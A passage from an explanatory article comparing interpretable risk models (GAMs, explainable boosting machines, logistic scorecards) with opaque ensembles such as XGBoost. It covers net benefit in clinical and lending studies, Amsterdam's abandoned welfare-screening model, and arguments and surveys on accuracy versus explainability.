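The second term is zero up to age 70, the knot, and then makes the line steeper. A 70-year-old gets 0.2 and a 90-year-old gets 1.4, compared with 0.6 and 1.2 under the straight line. Statisticians often use smooth cubic pieces instead, with three to five knots and straight ends. The result is still a logistic regression, but readers can't interpret a cubic spline's coefficients one at a time, so they need a graph of the whole curve.

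A generalized additive model, or GAM, does this for every predictor:

L = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Each f is a curve that the software estimates from the data, usually with a penalty for bending too much. The total is the log-odds, which the logistic function converts to a probability. A patient's risk still breaks down into one contribution per predictor, which the reader finds on a graph instead of multiplying the predictor's value by a coefficient.

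In *ParamBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) compared several kinds of GAM with linear or logistic regression on 11 datasets. They switched off interactions, so any improvement came from fitting curves instead of straight lines. In medical records of 130,157 people, the average log loss for predicting diabetes was 0.416 for logistic regression and 0.379 for an explainable boosting machine, a kind of GAM made from trees. The average squared error for predicting the strength of concrete fell from 112.9 to 28.2.

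On the same concrete data, the spline GAM scored 113.0, no better than a linear model. Splines can fit most of the curves that trees can, so the set-up is more likely to be at fault than the splines. The study also included no ordinary ensemble, so it shows how much curves add to a linear model but not how much of the accuracy gap remains.

Other results suggest that the remaining gap is often small. Caruana's additive model beat both tree ensembles on the pneumonia data, and Georgantas and Richiardi's boosted points, which are also additive, came close to XGBoost.

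### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses boosting to draw the curves. In outline, the software works like this:

1. Divide each predictor into bins, often a few hundred.
2. Give everyone the same starting log-odds.
3. Fit a very small tree that may use only age, and add a small fraction of its correction.
4. Do the same with the next predictor, and so on through the list.
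5. Repeat the cycle, often thousands of times, until predictions for held-back patients stop improving.
6. Add up all the trees for each predictor to make one curve.

The last step is possible because no tree mixes predictors. Here are three invented trees for age:

| | Under 60 | 60 to 74 | 75 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, split at 60 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Tree 2, split at 75 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
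| Tree 3, split at 60 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| **Sum** | **−0.04** | **+0.04** | **+0.11** |

Once the software has the sums, it can discard the trees. A thousand trees for age would reduce to the same kind of row, with more columns. In an ordinary ensemble, a tree might test age and then albumin, so its values could not be assigned to either predictor alone.

An auditor can look for odd steps in the finished curves. A sudden drop in risk at a round laboratory value may mean that doctors start treatment there, which is another form of the asthma problem. A jagged stretch at extreme ages may be based on only a few patients. Like coefficients, the curves can mislead when predictors are correlated or when someone reads the curves as causal effects.

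With only single-predictor curves, an EBM would fail on the heart valve example just as the plain regression did, because the curves for both predictors would be flat. The software can therefore add a limited number of predictor pairs. It first fits the single curves, then looks for the pairs that best explain the remaining errors and fits a grid of values for each. A reader can inspect ten grids as colored maps. The model does not include interactions among three or more predictors.

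Developers can also constrain the curves. Salvadé and Hillel predicted how Londoners travel, and required smooth curves in which longer journeys never made a mode of transport more attractive. These constraints removed implausible curves and raised the loss only slightly, from 0.6734 to 0.6757.

### Adding a boosted correction

A hybrid keeps the logistic scorecard and lets an ensemble correct it. Kanziga and colleagues first fit the scorecard and then train XGBoost to predict its errors. The hybrid probability is

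scorecard probability + weight × predicted error

The weight is largest when the scorecard is least certain, at a probability of 50%. With the settings used for East Africa, someone with a scorecard probability of 30% gets a weight of 0.70. If XGBoost predicts that this probability is 10 percentage points too low, the hybrid adds 7 points and gives 37%. A final step rescales all the probabilities.

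| AUC | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Hybrid | People in the least transparent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, Taiwan | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 | 65.1% |
| Having a bank account, East Africa | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 59.4% |

The hybrid is about as accurate as XGBoost on both datasets, but it gives up transparency for most people. Only about 6% fall in the class that Kanziga and colleagues call fully interpretable, though their measure exaggerates the loss for people with low probabilities. They note that this class contains the riskiest Taiwanese borrowers, 69.5% of whom defaulted. But a lender that refused the riskiest fifth of applicants would still have to explain many decisions that depended partly on the trees.

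Nearly all of the hybrid's improvement in Brier score in the East African data, from 0.158 to 0.085, comes from rescaling the probabilities. The plain logistic regression scored 0.088 when the researchers rescaled it in the same way. They had fitted it as if people with and without accounts were equally common, which inflates the probabilities when only 14% have one.

The opaque correction may not have been needed. The study tried no GAM or product terms, and its scorecard allowed the effect of each continuous predictor only to rise or only to fall. In the least transparent class, the correction relied mainly on phone access, age, being head of the household and country, which were all in the scorecard already. It tended to lower the predictions for Kenyans. Kanziga and colleagues think the scorecard's single coefficient for Kenya overstates account ownership among rural or less educated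 Kenyans. An analyst could try a product of country and education before adding several hundred trees.

A different hybrid, penalized logistic tree regression, which Dumitrescu and colleagues published in 2022, gives each effect found by decision trees its own coefficient in a penalized logistic regression. This makes the formula longer, but every part of it is visible.

### What still fits in a spreadsheet

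| Model | What the worksheet needs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with products | One more row per product |
| Logistic regression with splines | A few formulas with MAX for each curve |
| GAM with smooth curves | The spline formulas, or a table of points with interpolation |
| EBM | One lookup table per predictor and one grid per pair |
| Logistic regression with tree rules | One yes-or-no row per rule |
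| Hybrid with a boosted correction | The scorecard, plus software to run the trees |

An EBM with 15 predictors and 256 bins for each has at most 3,840 values, and each pair of predictors modelled on a grid of 32 by 32 bins adds 1,024. In Excel, the formula =VLOOKUP(C3,AgeTable,2,TRUE) finds the bin that contains the patient's age and returns its contribution. The sheet adds these contributions to the intercept and converts the total to a risk as before. Excel reads a blank age as zero, so if the age table starts at 18, the formula returns an error instead of a wrong risk. The sheet still has to check separately for blanks in counts such as earlier admissions, where zero is a valid entry.

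Nobody would check thousands of values by eye, so the graphs are for reading and the tables are for calculation. Test cases are still needed, preferably with some values exactly on the edge of a bin.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam chose an EBM to screen welfare applications and abandoned it after a trial on real applicants. The main account is Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025), an investigation with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city responded to a public records request by giving the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

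The model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to flag social assistance applications that deserved a closer look. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city trained it on historical data about which applications had required further investigation. It was supposed to reproduce the first screening by staff, who pass doubtful applications to an investigator. Flagged applications were not automatically refused, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports notes that such investigations can be traumatic.

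The city took unusual care. It hired consultants, brought in academics and asked for the opinion of a council of welfare recipients, which was sharply critical. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city adjusted the model, then piloted it on live applications, with an employee checking those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was still biased in the pilot and no more effective than case workers. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the remaining biases, including one against women, led the city to scrap the system.

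A readable model could not have prevented this by itself. Its curves show how each of the 15 inputs changes the score, but the city had to use real cases to measure whether the model wrongly flagged more women than men. The choice of outcome may have been a deeper problem. Smart Check was trained on past judgments about whom to investigate, so it could reproduce any bias in them, and a model trained to match past judgments can do little to improve on them. A tree ensemble trained on the same inputs and judgments would have had the same problem.

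## What is a gain in accuracy worth when the stakes are high?

A gain in accuracy is worth something only if it changes what someone does. If a hospital treats every patient with a risk above 10%, a new model that separates patients at 1% from patients at 3% will have a higher AUC, but the hospital will treat the same people. The AUC also doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a case of sepsis is usually much worse than giving antibiotics to a patient who didn't need them, but the AUC would be the same if the reverse were true.

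### Net benefit

In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed net benefit, a measure that covers both the decision and the cost of mistakes. It takes the relative cost from the threshold. Among ten patients whose risk is exactly 10%, one will have the outcome and nine won't. A doctor who is just willing to treat them accepts nine needless treatments to reach the one patient who needs it, so each needless treatment counts for a ninth of a useful one. With N patients and a threshold t,

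net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have a complication, and that a hospital gives a preventive drug to everyone above 10%. With a simple model, it treats 70 of the 100 and 250 others. With a flexible model, it treats 74 of the 100 and 240 others. Per 1,000 patients, the net benefits are:

Simple: 70 − 250/9 = 42.2

Flexible: 74 − 240/9 = 47.3

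The gain is 5.1 net true positives per 1,000 patients, or 0.0051 per patient, the unit papers use. It is worth as much as finding about five more patients without treating anyone else unnecessarily. The number of complications prevented is smaller. If the drug prevents a quarter of complications, the four extra true positives mean one fewer complication, and ten patients avoid a drug they didn't need.

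### How the threshold and calibration change the gain

The two models can be worth more or less to a hospital that acts at a different risk threshold. The table extends the example to two other ones.

| Threshold | False positives that cancel one true positive | Simple model: true, false | Flexible model: true, false | Net benefit per 1,000, simple and flexible | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 98, 780 | 98, 740 | 82.1 and 82.9 | 0.8 |
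| 10% | 9 | 70, 250 | 74, 240 | 42.2 and 47.3 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 45, 90 | 50, 84 | 22.5 and 29.0 | 6.5 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.78. That gap is the same for every hospital, but the gain at a 20% threshold is eight times the gain at 2%. A 2% threshold suits a cheap, harmless treatment, and at that threshold a hospital could treat all 1,000 patients without any model for a net benefit of 81.6.

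These figures assume that both models predict the right risks. Suppose instead that the flexible model underestimates risk, predicting 10% for patients whose real risk is 20%. A hospital with a 10% threshold then treats only the 134 patients in the bottom row. The net benefit is 50 − 84/9 = 40.7, slightly less than the simple model's 42.2. If the model instead overestimates risk, predicting 10% for patients whose real risk is 2%, the hospital treats the 838 patients in the top row, and the net benefit falls to 15.8. The AUC is still 0.78 in both cases.

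*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* cites a result by Van Calster and colleagues that a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates at every level never does worse than treating everyone or treating nobody. If a published model does worse than either, its predicted risks were wrong for the patients it was tested on, unless the difference is due to chance.

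### Gains in clinical studies

This result helps in judging studies that report a large advantage for ensembles. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, a 2026 study, predicted deaths using vital signs from patients' first day in intensive care. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit was 0.0481 for XGBoost and 0.0043 for logistic regression. The difference is 44 net true positives per 1,000 patients, almost nine times the gain in the invented example.

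But treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.0039, so the logistic regression was hardly better than no model. At a threshold of 20%, its net benefit was −0.1057, well below the zero for treating nobody. The published figures imply that about 10% of the patients died and that, if the regression ranked patients any better than chance, it gave at least 87% of the survivors a predicted risk above 20%. Its predicted risks were therefore far too high. This may be because the fitting gave extra weight to deaths, in which case a new intercept might remove much of the gap.

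*Machine learning prediction of PICC-associated thrombotic complications in critically ill patients*, a 2026 study of blood clots caused by catheters, shows the same pattern. Tree ensembles had the highest net benefit at most thresholds, while logistic regression did worse than treating nobody at thresholds above about 18%. Part of the ensembles' lead may again be due to poor calibration of the regression.

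*Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* compares recalibrated models in adults taking HIV drugs and finds only a tiny gap between a random forest and logistic regression. At a 10% risk threshold, the net benefit was 0.163 for the random forest and 0.161 for logistic regression, a gain equivalent to two more true positives per 1,000 people with no more false positives. XGBoost did worse than both.

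Fertility doctors would also gain little by switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, judging by *Development and internal temporal validation of an explainable XGBoost model*, which predicts pregnancy after frozen embryo transfer. Compared with transferring an embryo in every patient, using XGBoost with a 30% threshold would mean about 15 fewer failed transfers and 4 fewer pregnancies per 100 patients. Logistic regression would mean 12 fewer failed transfers and 3 fewer pregnancies. At that threshold, avoiding a failed transfer counts as much as 3/7 of a pregnancy, so XGBoost's advantage is equivalent to 0.3 pregnancies per 100 patients. The published counts are whole numbers, so rounding alone could reverse this advantage.

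Larger gains do occur. Wu and colleagues report each model's sensitivity and specificity on eight hospital datasets. In their laboratory data on strokes of unknown cause, switching from logistic regression to CatBoost would produce about 25 more true positives and about two more false positives per 1,000 patients. In the heart ultrasound data, the same switch would produce about five fewer true positives and about four fewer false positives per 1,000.

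The study's results on repeat fractures show that a high AUC does not guarantee a useful model. TabPFN had an AUC of 0.846, but at the cut-off used it identified only 7.7% of the patients who had another fracture. Logistic regression identified 6.5%, so a doctor relying on either model at that cut-off would miss more than nine in ten of these patients.

### Gains in lending

Lenders can measure the value of accuracy in loans and defaults. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, compared logistic regression with XGBoost on American credit bureau records for accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The report comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, with funding from JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. XGBoost raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883. Zhao and Cochran then simulated lenders that reject applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 3%, 5% or 7%.

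| Cut-off | Applicants approved, logistic | Applicants approved, XGBoost | Defaulters approved, logistic | Defaulters approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.18% | 67.66% | 12.40% | 11.23% |
| 5% | 74.88% | 76.00% | 22.03% | 18.88% |
| 7% | 81.01% | 81.18% | 31.84% | 27.15% |

A cautious lender would mainly gain customers, and a lender to riskier borrowers would mainly avoid defaults. At the sample's default rate of 2.25%, for every 100,000 applicants, the cautious lender, with the 3% cut-off, would approve about 2,500 more people who repay and 26 fewer who default. The lender with the 7% cut-off would approve about 280 more who repay and 106 fewer who default.

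Net benefit combines these into one number. A lender that breaks even at a 3% risk of default loses as much on one default as it earns on 32 good loans. For that lender, XGBoost's gain in accuracy is worth about 3,400 extra good loans per 100,000 applicants. For a lender that breaks even at 7%, one default cancels the earnings from 13 good loans, and the gain is worth about 1,700. If the first lender earned a hypothetical $150 on each good loan, XGBoost would bring in about $5 more per applicant. That is $5 million a year for a bank with a million applicants and $10,000 for a credit union with 2,000.

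XGBoost's AUC advantage shrank to only 0.002 when Zhao and Cochran built both models on an existing credit score and bank account data instead of full credit records. At the 7% cut-off, XGBoost would refuse about 2,350 more applicants per 100,000, of whom about 86 would have defaulted. Since that is a default rate of only 3.6%, a lender that really breaks even at 7% would lose money by switching to XGBoost, despite its higher AUC.

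Zhao and Cochran suggest that a 4% rise in approvals could mean two million more credit card accounts a year in the United States. This estimate is too high, because some lenders already use machine learning and an applicant refused by one lender may get a card from another. The simulations also tested the models on accounts from the same two years as those used to fit them, which is easier than predicting defaults after the economy has changed.

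XGBoost did worse than logistic regression on another set of 150,000 borrowers. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* reports a net benefit, averaged over a range of thresholds, of 0.0103 for XGBoost, 0.0116 for logistic regression and 0.0115 for a points score with four predictors. The setup did not favor XGBoost, because the researchers fixed its settings and reduced several measurements to yes-or-no columns, which removes detail that trees can use. On spam email, XGBoost did better, scoring 0.343 to logistic regression's 0.303, a gain in net benefit of 40 per 1,000 messages.

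The value of accuracy also depends on who benefits from it. Alonso and Carbó (2021), in *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, estimated that a bank using XGBoost instead of a penalized logistic regression could hold 12.4% to 17% less regulatory capital, which protects depositors against losses. The bank would save money, but everyone else would benefit only if the lower risk estimates are right.

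In a competitive market, some of the profit comes at the expense of other lenders. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models to Predict Corporate Bankruptcy* (2022) simulated such a market, in which each lender charges a company

interest margin = odds of default × 45% + the margin charged to the safest companies

where 45% is the share of a loan that the lender loses in a default. For a predicted risk of 2%, the first term is 0.92 percentage points, and for 1% it is 0.45. A lender whose model wrongly predicts 1% therefore offers the cheaper loan and attracts a customer on whom it should expect to lose money. A random forest designed for survival data earned large profits in this market, but part of such a profit is a transfer from lenders with worse models.

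*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) measured how much profit a readable rule gives up in marketing, where a mistake costs little. It compared a neural network for choosing whom to send a mailing with a readable rule of three clauses. The rule earned 23 cents less per person than the network, or 7.5% of the network's profit, but 16% more than mailing everybody. These figures imply that the rule kept a little over 60% of the network's gain over mailing everybody.

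### What does opacity cost?

An ensemble costs more to check than a short formula, but published figures for the extra cost are harder to find than figures for the gain in accuracy. Logistic scores also need validation and monitoring, so the relevant cost is only what the ensemble adds. Zhao and Cochran describe three kinds of extra work for a lender but don't estimate their cost: using tools to explain the model's decisions, testing whether those explanations are sound, and searching for inputs that act as proxies for race or sex. Their XGBoost models used many variables and had no constraints to make them easier to explain, so a bank that simplifies its model for that purpose may not get the full gain in accuracy.

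Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022), in *Machine learning in credit risk*, tried to measure the burden that different models place on a bank's supervisors. They weighted each kind of risk by how often regulatory texts mention it, and found that statistical risks matter more when a model sets a bank's capital, while technology and the treatment of customers matter more in credit scoring. The number of mentions shows what regulators worry about, but it may be a poor guide to the cost of compliance.

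Even without a published price, an institution can work out how much extra cost it could justify. Suppose the flexible model in the worked example costs $100,000 a year more to validate, run and monitor than the simple one. A hospital that scores 10,000 patients a year gains 51 net true positives at about $2,000 each. A clinic that scores 500 gains between two and three, at about $39,000 each. A vendor can spread the development cost over many hospitals, but each hospital still has to test the model on its own patients, as the widely varying thresholds of the second Epic Sepsis Model showed.

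### Accuracy first, or reasons first?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put proven accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments that made sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful. In London's view, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a plausible account of why it should. Some writers go further and warn that insisting on interpretable medical AI could be a "lethal prejudice", because patients would die from errors that a more accurate model would avoid.

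This argument is strong when the gain is large and someone has demonstrated it in practice. If a trial found that an ensemble prevented 20 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the best readable model, a hospital would need a very good reason to reject the ensemble. A gain of two net true positives per 1,000, as in the HIV study, is almost no reason to choose one model over the other.

Most of the gains above also have not been "proven" by the standard used for drugs. Regulators normally approve a drug after trials in which patients receive it, whereas these studies tested models on data from past patients. The pneumonia project's neural networks also did best on past patients, but their developers judged them too risky to use. London's argument therefore supports running trials of ensembles, but gives little support to adopting one because of its AUC.

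The comparison with drugs can also be used to argue against black-box models. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls answers without understanding "intellectual debt". A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works may not foresee how it will interact with another. A hospital could likewise fail to foresee how two models will interact if it uses one to diagnose patients and the other to choose which of them get a scarce treatment.

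Joshua Hatherley, also a philosopher, defends interpretability in medicine. He argues that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it sensibly, and that doctors may ignore a system they can't follow. The evidence for this practical claim is mixed. Hospitals adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model without seeing its formula, and participants in the apartment experiments did not rely more on a model when they could see its coefficients.

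Others hold that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, however accurate such decisions are on average. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) lists what a person can do with a faithful explanation: check the data, appeal against faulty logic, consider legal action or improve their position. Glenn Rodríguez needed such an explanation when he found an error in his COMPAS inputs. A more accurate formula would not have helped him if the error had remained.

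This claim is stronger in lending and criminal justice than in medicine. Patients and doctors usually want the same result, but a refused borrower or a prisoner faces an institution with interests of its own. But accuracy matters to these people too. Among applicants with recent credit problems in Zhao and Cochran's simulation, the cautious lender approved 8.5% with logistic regression and 13.1% with XGBoost, or 46 more of every 1,000. Those 46 would surely prefer a loan to a clearer explanation of a refusal. With XGBoost, 869 of every 1,000 would still be refused, and the reasons the lender owes them would be harder to check.

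If the gain is that large, it may be best to use the ensemble and spend some of the profit on good explanations, corrections and appeals. An ensemble that adds negligible accuracy, as with the models built on credit scores, gives applicants worse explanations without benefiting them.

A third argument is that opacity hides faults that accuracy tests can't find, such as the asthma pattern. This argument carries less weight when the gain in accuracy is larger. Suppose a hidden fault would reduce net true positives by 50 per 1,000 patients. The flexible model's advantage of 5.1 per 1,000 would then disappear if its chance of having such a fault were more than about 10 percentage points higher than the readable model's. The threshold is 4 points for a gain of 2 and 80 points for a gain of 40.

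Nobody can estimate that chance from one pneumonia project. Being able to read a model doesn't remove it, since the same researchers overlooked the pattern for chest pain for years. But the calculation shows why a small gain in accuracy is a weak reason to give up the ability to read a model. The relevant gain is also the one over the best readable model. If an additive model recovers four of the five net true positives, the black box adds only one.

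### What does the public prefer?

People say they want both accuracy and explanations, and lean towards accuracy if they have to choose. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated how important it was for an accurate AI system to be explainable in each of 20 uses. The typical rating was five out of five for reviewing parole and two for organizing pictures. In another, participants considered systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated explanations as slightly less important for the more accurate systems, but the average never fell below 3.7 out of five.

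In two further studies, participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability for uses such as allocating vaccines and hiring staff. They moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average, they chose a point on the accurate side, and they moved further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. People in the earlier studies had cared most about explanations under those same conditions.

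The preference for accuracy was modest. In the larger slider study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the scale, so many participants probably leaned towards explanation. The effect of higher stakes was extremely small when each person saw only one version of the scenarios. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy by the number of mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

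Citizens' juries, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before they answer, tend to take a similar view of medicine. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* (2021), jurors valued explanations less in health care than in other fields. Those who favored accuracy pointed to the effect of decisions on people's lives and to more efficient services. Those who favored explanations wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and staff to be able to find and correct bias.

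The slider studies are a poor guide to choosing between a logistic score and an ensemble. One end of the slider was a system that is "not at all accurate", which nobody would want however clear its explanations, whereas the models that hospitals and banks compare are usually close in accuracy. A more useful survey would ask people whether they would give up a formula their doctor can check so that the hospital finds four more patients in every 1,000 and treats ten fewer needlessly. It would then repeat the question with a gain ten times as large.
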